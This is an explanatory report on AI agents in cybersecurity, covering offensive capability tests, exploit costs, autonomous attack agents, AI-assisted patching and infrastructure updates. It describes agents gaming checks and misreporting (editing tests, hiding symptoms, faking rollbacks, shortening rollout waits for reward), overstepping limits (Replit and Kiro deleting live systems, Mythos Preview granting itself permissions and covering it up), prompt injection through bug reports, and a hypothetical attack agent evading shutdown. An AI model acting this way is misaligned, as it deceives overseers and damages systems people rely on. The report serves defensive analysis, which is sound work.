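The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the agents' abilities, because larger budgets or better tools could have improved the results. It is less convincing as a prediction of success against a real company, where an attacker would start outside the network and people might be watching. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating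 the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

In September 2026, Irregular gave agents attack goals against current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy seems less likely to reflect a general ability to break into anything.

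### What an attempt costs

The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts. If an attacker targeted a different company each time and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one break-in would be 95%.

This helps an extortionist, who may not care which company pays. A spy who wants one ministry's files gains much less, because 58 failed attacks elsewhere don't help the spy get them.

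A real attack takes more than paying for the model. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers on what else an attacker would need to do, such as getting into the network and avoiding or outpacing its defenders. The AI company's safeguards and monitoring would be a further obstacle.

Open models are cheaper but weaker. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. These prices are per run, whether or not the run succeeds, and neither open model got as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.6. But if open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one comparable to the original GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects such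 models during 2027.

### How fast cyber task length doubles

AISI measures time horizons for cybersecurity much as METR does for software work. It has expert timings for just over a third of its tasks and uses estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different years are comparable. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

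In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model only moves the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a faster pace.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reaches a similar result with different data. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. It places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

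Earlier forecasts implied much slower progress. In June 2025 Peters estimated that the best models could complete six-minute attack tasks half the time, and that this length was doubling about every five months. On that trend, that length would still have been under half an hour in May 2026. By then Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The two sets of tasks differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

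The best models therefore now have little trouble with single, self-contained attack tasks that take four hours. But the same version of Mythos Preview may finish a twenty-hour network attack only about half the time, probably because mistakes carry over from one step to the next. AISI's six longest tasks are too few to show the length at which success rates begin to fall, and without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

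### What attackers have done with agents

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is the best-documented case of a state using agents in this way. Anthropic disclosed it that November and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, including searching for weaknesses and copying data.

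Irregular sees the campaign as skilled people getting useful help, though that figure has led people to describe it as autonomous. The human operators chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. They had good reason to check, because the model sometimes reported weaknesses that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

The two accounts are compatible, because the model can carry out most of the individual actions while people make most of the judgements. If the AI's share applied to all the work in a 10,000-hour operation, people would still have to work 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The same staff could then run five to ten times as many operations, though any time spent checking false findings would reduce that number, and someone without skills still couldn't run one alone.

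The Zero Energy results suggest that agents could now take over more of those remaining decisions, but published accounts of real attacks do not yet show how many. The Jakarta Post reports that separate "AI-assisted" attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after an "AI-powered" hack. Neither account explains what the AI did, which could be anything from drafting a deceptive email to breaking in without human help, so the attacks are weak evidence of autonomy.

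### Campaigns that last for weeks

Some analysts use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for a future system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would be as skilled as a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly an intelligence agency.

Besides breaking into networks, a HACCA would need to set up and run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defences changed. An operator could do some of this for it, but each contact might help investigators trace the attack. Attackers therefore have a reason to give a HACCA more independence even when they could direct it themselves.

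Extending past trends gives a date between 2028 and 2030 if doubling times are seven months for software tasks and eight for cybersecurity. With AISI's later figure of 4.7 months, and counting from the start of 2026, the same method gives a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. Neither range is very reliable, because the tests behind these trends measure self-contained tasks that need little stealth or long-term planning. METR found in May 2026 that agents were still much weaker at stealth and long-term planning than at engineering.

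A HACCA could also become a threat to its operator. An attacker would want it to survive attempts to shut it down, but that ability would also make it harder for the attacker to stop. If it then began choosing its own targets, it would be both maliciously deployed and misaligned, and arresting the operator might not end the attack. States might not deploy one for fear of escalating a conflict, but a criminal group with a cheap copy would have less reason to hold back.

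### Do defenders gain as much?

Software maintainers can also use agents to look for flaws, and they have several advantages over attackers. They can give the agent all the code, start the search before release and work without hiding. AI companies can also give defenders early access to their strongest models, and once users install a maintainer's fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw against them.

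Mozilla provides the best evidence for this argument. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two AI pilot schemes in the British government have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. AISI also tried several leading models on its own systems, and each found something worth fixing.

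These counts don't show how many flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a defender has fixed 90% of the flaws that agents can find. An attacker who finds ten of the original flaws at random would still have a 65% chance that at least one is unfixed. That chance is lower if both sides use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws, and higher if the attacker's model is newer.

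Agents also seem to be better at finding flaws than at running a defence. Simbian, which sells AI-run security operations, tested leading models on records of real activity, and SecurityBrief reports that the models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian used its own benchmark, so other groups would need to confirm the result, but it suggests that organisations still need people to notice an attack and respond.

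Many organisations can't make much use of the defenders' advantages. Mozilla controls its code and can send an update to its users, but a hospital or a regional water company often depends on old systems that only a supplier can change, and it may have nobody on duty at night. A published fix can even put such organisations in more danger for a while, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

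Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributes the expected rise in incidents to long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and use on a huge scale, not to new methods invented by AI (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). If he is right, agents will help defenders most at organisations that can already repair their systems quickly, while attackers will have the advantage against those that can't.

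## What can go wrong when an AI system finds and fixes a software vulnerability?

Organisations that can repair their software quickly have the most to gain from agents, but using agents for repairs also carries risks. An agent that fixes a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) reads text from strangers, often builds a working attack, and then writes code that thousands of machines may run. An agent can also mistakenly write a patch that passes every test but leaves the flaw exploitable.

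Suppose a small team maintains a free program that hospitals use to display scans. A stranger reports that a malformed image crashes the program, and attaches the image. The team gives the report to an AI agent and asks it to fix the bug.

### From the report to the cause

A person would normally check whether a reported flaw is plausible and whether someone has already reported it. An agent that takes over this work needs access to the team's inbox or its private list of reported flaws. Anyone can send a report, so an attacker can easily put a prompt injection in one. The list is also worth stealing because it describes flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

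The agent then reproduces the crash, which requires the program's code, build tools, downloaded packages and a test machine. A careful engineer would first isolate that machine from important systems, since the stranger's image might contain an attack. A misaligned agent might claim to have reproduced the crash when it hadn't.

Finding the cause takes longer, because a program often crashes far from the original mistake. For example, it might record the wrong width when it opens an image file and crash only when it draws the image. The agent needs to read all the code and its history, and pause the running program to inspect it. A person would check that the explanation accounts for the crash and doesn't just describe where it happened. A misaligned agent may settle for the first explanation that lets it finish. An outsider who once contributed code could also have left a comment that misleads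 the agent about the cause.

### Confirming the flaw creates an attack

Many crashes are harmless, so the agent has to find out whether an attacker could exploit the one it has found. The most convincing proof is a working attack. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, point out that building an attack is hard but checking whether it works usually takes little effort. An agent can therefore keep trying until an attack succeeds, provided it has a machine running the vulnerable version and permission to attack that machine. A person would normally decide how much proof to seek, since a crash is often reason enough for a fix.

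After this step, the session's notes, test files and scripts can together be used to attack any hospital that hasn't installed the fix. Copies may remain in the agent's memory, the session record and the backups, and an outsider who steals them gets the attack without having to develop it. A malicious operator can give an agent the same task as an honest maintainer and end the session at this point. Until then, the two sessions may look identical. A misaligned agent now has both an attack and the skill to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been given tasks of this kind.

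text's source title if present, and there is none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
An AI system can help turn a published security warning into a working attack within hours. On 26 March 2026, the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, published an advisory about a flaw registered as CVE-2026-4747, which let an outsider take full control of some servers over the network. The advisory credited Nicholas Carlini, "using Claude, Anthropic". Three days later, the security company Calif asked Claude to turn the advisory into a working attack. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (2026), this took about eight hours of elapsed time, of which Claude worked for about four.

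Those four hours are running time, not the time people spent working. People gave Claude the advisory, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to work in, an earlier attack on FreeBSD to learn from, and 44 prompts. In some prompts, the user rejected approaches that an outside attacker couldn't have used, and several of the last prompts were only about the write-up. In one prompt, the user asked which virtual machine Claude had stopped and told it to leave another session's machine alone. An agent can evidently disturb other sessions even when it is only setting up a test.

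The target was also easier to attack than many others. Calif notes that this version of FreeBSD lacked protections that are standard on modern Linux systems. A reader commented under the article that Claude had refused to build the same attack, so the model's refusals may depend on how someone asks.

Anthropic later made a larger claim for a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which it said had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the flaw (quoted in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*). The blog flyingpenguin (2026) objects that Anthropic's announcement mentioned neither the earlier patch nor Calif's attack, which used the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had to find an unknown flaw, while Calif's attack started from a published description. Calif's result is more worrying for anyone running FreeBSD, because every attacker can read an advisory.

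### From the patch to the release

The agent needs to change a copy of the code to write the patch, but a person can still decide whether to accept the change. That person would normally check that the patch removes the cause of the vulnerability, breaks nothing else and contains nothing unrelated. A misaligned agent could hide the crash a flaw causes without removing the flaw, or add code for its own use. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) relays a report that, in an early case, Mythos Preview gave itself unauthorized permissions and covered this up.

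A malicious operator can use an AI agent to offer patches to other people's projects. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did this by hand with XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, and tried to plant a back door (a hidden way in). According to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025), open-source communities had historically assumed that all contributors meant well. With agents, one person could maintain many such identities, each with a record of useful fixes.

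To test the patch, the agent needs to run the patched program on the stranger's image and run the project's own tests. It doesn't need permission to edit those tests, and an agent with that permission can make a bad patch pass. Altered test software could also let a bad patch pass without the agent's knowledge. A person would read the results and consider what the tests don't cover.

To disclose a flaw and release the fix, the AI system needs access to the accounts the team uses to publish advisories and new versions. People normally decide the date, because an early announcement tells attackers about a flaw that users can't yet fix. The OpenAI model that posted its training trick on GitHub against instructions made this kind of mistake with fairly harmless material. An outsider with the release credentials could send their own code to every hospital, and a malicious operator might never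 disclose the flaw.

### How good are automated patches?

The largest public test of such systems is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

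DARPA's average cost of $152 per task isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. Slides from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* show that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw existed or a verdict on someone else's report. The seven competing teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. A single good system should cost less, because that figure includes failed attempts and a lot of duplicated work.

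The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and, according to CyberScoop, none of the six in C programs.

These figures count only patches that passed the competition's scoring, which ran each patch against the crash-causing inputs that all the teams had found. A patch can pass this test and still be incorrect. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then examined every patch that had passed the automatic checks. Claude Code, a general programming agent, produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but correct patches for only 33. The other agent, built for security work, produced passing patches for 57 flaws and correct patches for 31.

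Some of the faulty patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges, which would be a serious fault in a program for hospital scans. Another patch introduced a memory leak, which makes a program gradually use up the computer's memory.

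The finalists' own systems varied even more. Team Atlanta, the winner, had a patch accuracy of 84%, but two other teams reached only 32% and 23%, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. One team reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch. The more accurate systems tested patches against several crash-causing inputs, kept attacking the patched program, or used a model to criticise the patch.

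Current models would probably do better than a model from early 2025. However, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' test-passing changes, which suggests that a change can still pass tests without being acceptable.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 90 pass the tests, and 9 of those 90 leave the flaw open. A team that relies on the tests releases all 90, so one in ten of its fixes doesn't work. If a second, independent check catches 6 of the 9 bad patches, the team releases 84 patches, of which 3 are bad, or one in 28.

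In Zhang and colleagues' study, manual review of at least 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 80 hours, which is at most 44 minutes per patch. At 45 minutes each, checking 90 patches would take 67.5 hours, or about 11 hours for every bad patch caught. Writing the patches costs far less than reviewing them. The two agents' model use in the study cost $341 in total, while 80 hours of review would cost $400 even at $5 an hour.

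The value of the check depends on how many patches are faulty and how independent the check is:

| 90 patches that pass the tests | Faulty | Caught | Faulty patches released | Reviewer hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten faulty, check catches two thirds | 9 | 6 | 3 of 84 | 11 |
| One in ten faulty, check catches one third | 9 | 3 | 6 of 87 | 23 |
| Faulty as often as Claude Code's in the study, check catches two thirds | 34 | 23 | 11 of 67 | 3 |

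In the last row, "faulty" includes patches that fix the flaw but damage something else. The middle row shows what could happen if the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the tests, for instance because the reviewer is a copy of the agent's own model. All three rows assume that the check never rejects a good patch.

A third check as good as the second would catch 2 of the 3 bad patches left in the first row. It would take another 63 hours, or more than 31 hours for each bad patch caught. A team with little time would do better to spend those hours on the patches where a mistake would be most dangerous.

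### More findings than maintainers can handle

Few teams have that many hours. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can look for flaws in their own software. It started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The company also scans open-source programs itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far its findings in open-source programs had got by 2 November:

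| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the flaws reported to them. This figure includes fixes that nobody may have verified or installed, so the results show a backlog in patching but provide no evidence about patch quality.

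The security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That rate includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much less accurate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports in November and analysed 34. Nineteen of those weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Curl may be unusual because many people had already searched its code for flaws, but its maintainers still had to read the false reports before dismissing them.

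The number of fixes is disputed. Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, along with 1,654 duplicates. In September, according to VulnCheck, the dashboard showed 421 fixes. The dashboard's total has since risen by 208, but the ledger's has risen by only 15. Delay may explain part of the gap, because the ledger omits a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders couldn't check the data.

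Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three reasons for the low number of patches: it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have now passed for the earliest reports, though many others are recent. The overload looks real, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were much faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

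Reviewing one patch for each of the 5,087 reported flaws, at 45 minutes each, would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. That averages less than six hours for each of the 680 affected projects, but some have much more to review than others, and the estimate leaves out sorting the reports and writing the patches. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers had already brought a release forward in October because of one serious flaw, and fixed 21 others in the same release. Volunteers under such pressure may start accepting patches without reading them, and then nobody would be checking for faulty or malicious ones.

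The backlog is also a security risk. Someone who stole the details of the roughly 4,500 reported but unpatched findings would have a head start on attacking hundreds of programs. Until a maintainer has been told of a flaw, Anthropic's ledger shows little more than a digital fingerprint, which proves that the record exists without revealing its contents.

### The time between a fix and an attack

Calif had a working attack three days after the FreeBSD advisory, but users usually take much longer to install a fix. Gunnar Hellekson, an executive at the software company Red Hat, estimates in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that the largest US companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. An official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* puts the average at 491 days in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

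The dangerous period is roughly the time users take to install the fix, minus the time attackers take to build the attack. If agents cut the attackers' time from 30 days to 3, a company that installs fixes after 40 days is exposed for 37 days instead of 10, nearly four times as long. A hospital that takes 491 days is exposed for 488 days instead of 461, an increase of only 6%. Faster attacks therefore remove much of the protection that reasonably prompt organisations had, but make little difference to the slowest, which had little protection to begin with.

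Hellekson also says that, by some measures, attackers now exploit flaws seven days before anyone else knows they exist. He sells software support, and an average can cover very different cases. But holding back a fix for any flaw already under attack gives attackers more time.

There is less evidence that the rise in new findings has led to more attacks. On a podcast published by Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed figures for the first half of 2026 in which the number of registered flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited was not growing from year to year. These figures include only attacks that someone noticed, and they end before the strongest models of the autumn appeared. They also count exploited flaws rather than individual attacks, so one flaw used against a thousand hospitals counts once.

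Leaving flaws unpatched is harmful. A 2025 report by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by IT Brew, found that about one in five breaches not caused by error or misuse began with an exploited flaw. Secrecy is also becoming a less reliable protection, because someone else's agent may find the flaw. According to flyingpenguin, the security company AISLE tested eight freely available models on the FreeBSD flaw after it became public, and all eight detected it, including a small, very cheap one. Detecting a known flaw is easier than discovering it, but the result suggests that many people could now search for similar flaws.

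For a flaw already under attack, the team should release a patch as soon as it passes the tests. In the example above, 81 of the 90 patches work, and each day of delay leaves all 90 flaws open. A patch that fails to close such a flaw usually leaves users little worse off, provided the team keeps checking and tells them if they need another update. When nobody else seems to know about a flaw, a 45-minute second check is easier to justify, because a faulty patch would show attackers where to look while users believed they were safe. A patch that adds a new flaw is worse in both cases, since it endangers people who were safe before they installed it.

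## What can go wrong when an AI system updates critical infrastructure software?

If an update breaks the controllers of a water company's pumps, the company may be unable to restart them or switch to others while a town is using the water. By contrast, if an update breaks a hospital's image viewer, the staff can usually restart the computer or use another one.

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. The organisations that run these systems use ordinary office computers, but they also depend on operational technology, which controls physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies apply the term even to a building's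 fire control systems and door access controls.

### Why operational technology is harder to update

A pump controller may stay in service for decades. Its supplier may have gone out of business, and its operator may have no spare for testing updates. Operators can often install updates only during planned shutdowns. If these come every six months, an update that arrives at a random time waits three months on average. Operators can't restart some equipment on demand because doing so would stop a pump that has no backup.

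A fault can also injure people. CISA's examples of operational technology include systems that control dams, treat wastewater and direct traffic. Some of these systems have strict timing requirements, so an update that delays a controller's response by half a second could be dangerous.

CISA divides an industrial site's computers into levels, from the sensors and motors at the bottom to the business network at the top. Language models usually work at the top, on data sent up from the lower levels. CISA recommends this arrangement, with data flowing out of the operational network and no permanent route back in for the AI system. An agent that installs updates can't work this way because it has to change the devices themselves.

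### One update, step by step

Suppose a water company wants to install a security update on 40,000 remote controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves. A careful team would first list the devices, their software versions and what each one does. It would then choose the right update for each model, test it on spare controllers and install it in stages. The team would check that the pumps still work normally and restore the old version if they don't.

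If an agent does this work, each cause of harm can enter at every step:

| Step | Misaligned agent | Compromised agent | Maliciously deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Guesses the model of any device that doesn't answer | Obeys text that an outsider put in a device's description | Collects a map for a later attack |
| Choice | Postpones a security update to avoid a restart | Accepts a tampered update | Picks an old version with a known flaw |
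| Testing | Tests one model and reports that all of them passed | Relies on altered test software | Checks that the sabotage works |
| Staged rollout | Shortens the waiting periods | Gives an outsider a way to reach every device | Sends harmful software to all devices at once |
| Verification | Counts a device as healthy because it answers | Trusts false readings from a tampered device | Deletes the logs |
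| Reversal | Reports that it restored the old version when it didn't | Restores a copy that an outsider has altered | Destroys the saved copies |

The agent can compile most of the inventory with read-only access and test on a few spare controllers, but from the rollout onwards it needs permission to change all 40,000 devices. The inventory itself is also sensitive. CISA lists asset inventories and network diagrams among the data that attackers value most, because they stay useful for years.

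The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of an organisation that tells an agent to keep a system running as much of the time as possible. The agent then switches off security updates because they require restarts. The incentive to do this would be particularly strong in operational technology, where each restart is expensive.

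In the other example, an agent has permission to install patches on all of a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the employee has no authority to delete logs. This is another confused deputy attack, but it comes from inside the company and is combined with a sensible request.

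### What CrowdStrike and SolarWinds show about scale

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many business computers, released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft estimated the crashed devices at less than 1% of all Windows machines.

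CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never had to look there. The tool that checked new updates wrongly assumed that all 21 would be available, so it passed the update.

CrowdStrike had not released this kind of update in stages. It now does, and it lets customers decide when and where to install these updates.

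Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that were already crashing at every startup, and people had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows computers online with the affected software was back to about 99% of its usual level. Repairs by hand would be slower for a water company, whose technicians would have to drive to each pumping station rather than walk from desk to desk as they could in an office.

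The SolarWinds attackers relied on customers' trust in updates. From March 2020, the company unknowingly distributed tampered versions of Orion, its network monitoring program, with genuine signatures. It estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed them. The US government later found that the attackers had gone further into the systems of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of that upper estimate.

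The malicious code hidden in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye, the security company that discovered it in December 2020. An agent that checked the update's signature, tested it on a spare machine and waited a day between stages would still have approved it. Customers who installed updates promptly were the ones at risk. Restoring the old version wasn't enough, because the attackers might already have stolen passwords or opened other ways in. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion systems or switch them off.

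An agent that handles updates for many organisations could repeat either failure, by spreading a fault as fast as CrowdStrike did or by passing on a tampered update that every customer accepts because it comes from the usual source. The package worms of 2026 spread partly through this kind of trust in a familiar source.

### How long should the agent wait between stages?

Suppose the water company installs its update on 1% of the 40,000 controllers, then on 10% and then on all of them. The update has a fault that stops a controller six hours after installation. For simplicity, each stage installs instantly, and the company halts the rollout as soon as the first controller fails.

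| Wait between stages | Time to reach every controller if nothing fails | Controllers with the faulty update when the first one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 40,000 |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 4,000 |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 400 |

With one-hour waits, the agent finishes the rollout four hours before the first 400 controllers fail at hour six. Another 3,600 fail at hour seven. The company has at most two hours after the first failures to restore the old version on the other 36,000, which would otherwise fail at hour eight. With eight-hour waits, 400 controllers fail and the remaining 39,600 never receive the update.

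In general, if the company waits longer between stages than the fault takes to appear, the damage is confined to the first stage, but if it waits less than half that time, the fault reaches everything. The company can't know in advance how long a fault will take to appear, so it has to choose a wait that covers the conditions under which faults are likely to appear. For example, water use rises and falls over a day, so a 24-hour wait would include both the morning peak and low overnight use. A 24-hour wait would still have been far too short for the code in the SolarWinds updates.

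The size and makeup of each stage also matter. If a fault affects only one controller in 1,000, it has a 33% chance of showing up among the first 400 and a 98% chance of showing up among 4,000. An agent might choose 400 new controllers for the first stage because they are the easiest to reach, and it would then miss any fault that occurs only in an old model.

Suppose the agent's training or instructions reward finishing quickly. Most of a staged rollout is waiting. Even an agent that works five times as fast as a person can't speed up an eight-hour wait, so it can save much time only by waiting less. If it waits one hour after each stage, including the last, it can report success at hour three and receive its full score before the fault appears at hour six. If scoring stops at the final report, the shorter wait scores better whether or not the update is faulty, so training would push the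 agent towards it.

The tradeoff is different for the company. If one update in 50 has such a fault, one-hour waits save 14 hours on every rollout but add 39,600 affected controllers when the fault occurs. That is an average of 792 more affected controllers per rollout, or about 57 for every hour saved. The agent would take these controllers into account only if the scoring continued long enough to include them.

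The agent can cut the waits short without openly disobeying its instructions. If it is told to continue "once the devices are stable", it can count ten minutes without problems as stable. If it is told to wait eight hours, it may leave out that number when it summarises its earlier work. This is a prediction based on how training rewards behaviour, and the cases so far of agents damaging live systems had other causes.

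### Agents that have damaged live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming tools company. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

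The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion, because a less persistent user might have accepted it and lost the data for good. At a water company, a similar claim could lead staff to replace controllers that only needed their previous software restored, or to leave them switched off.

The second case is disputed. The Financial Times reported, according to Reuters, that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's own programming agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported a second outage linked to Amazon's AI tools.

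Amazon blamed the December interruption on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI, and called the claim about a second event "entirely false". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users change that setting.

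Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro had deleted the environment. If it had, both explanations could be partly right, in that someone gave the tool too much access and the tool then chose a drastic way to make the change. Amazon is right that any developer tool could have run into the same access problem, but most tools delete only what a person tells them to delete.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, and Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks the new rule is hard to square with simple user error. The rule proves little either way, since peer review would help whether the tool or the user was at fault, and a company might introduce it after an ordinary human mistake.

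A smaller incident followed in August 2026, according to an ABC News report highlighted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the removal. The harm was trivial, but the agent had altered a live system that belonged to somebody else, as OpenAI's agents had done on a much larger scale at Hugging Face a month earlier.

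None of these cases involves an agent updating a power, water or transport system. The agencies' 2026 guidance doesn't cite one either, and its examples of update agents are hypothetical. The absence of cases offers some reassurance, but it may mean only that few operators have given agents access to such equipment, as CISA's account of where language models usually work would suggest. Operators also have little reason to publicise faults they fixed quietly. The documented cases show that agents can make unauthorised and destructive changes to live systems, but they provide no failure rate for infrastructure.

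### What the official guidance allows

The December 2025 principles cover many kinds of AI, including the simpler models that some plants already use to predict when a machine will need repair. CISA and its partners are much more cautious about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise operators to test AI systems away from live equipment first, to keep a person involved whenever AI actively controls machinery, and to make sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a worker's own senses. For example, after a bad update, a technician may hear a pump straining before the software detects a problem.

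The agencies' May 2026 guidance on agents advises organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It recommends that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when human approval is needed. Agents should get approval before any action that is hard to reverse or where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a system reset. They should also stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Until standards mature, organisations should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

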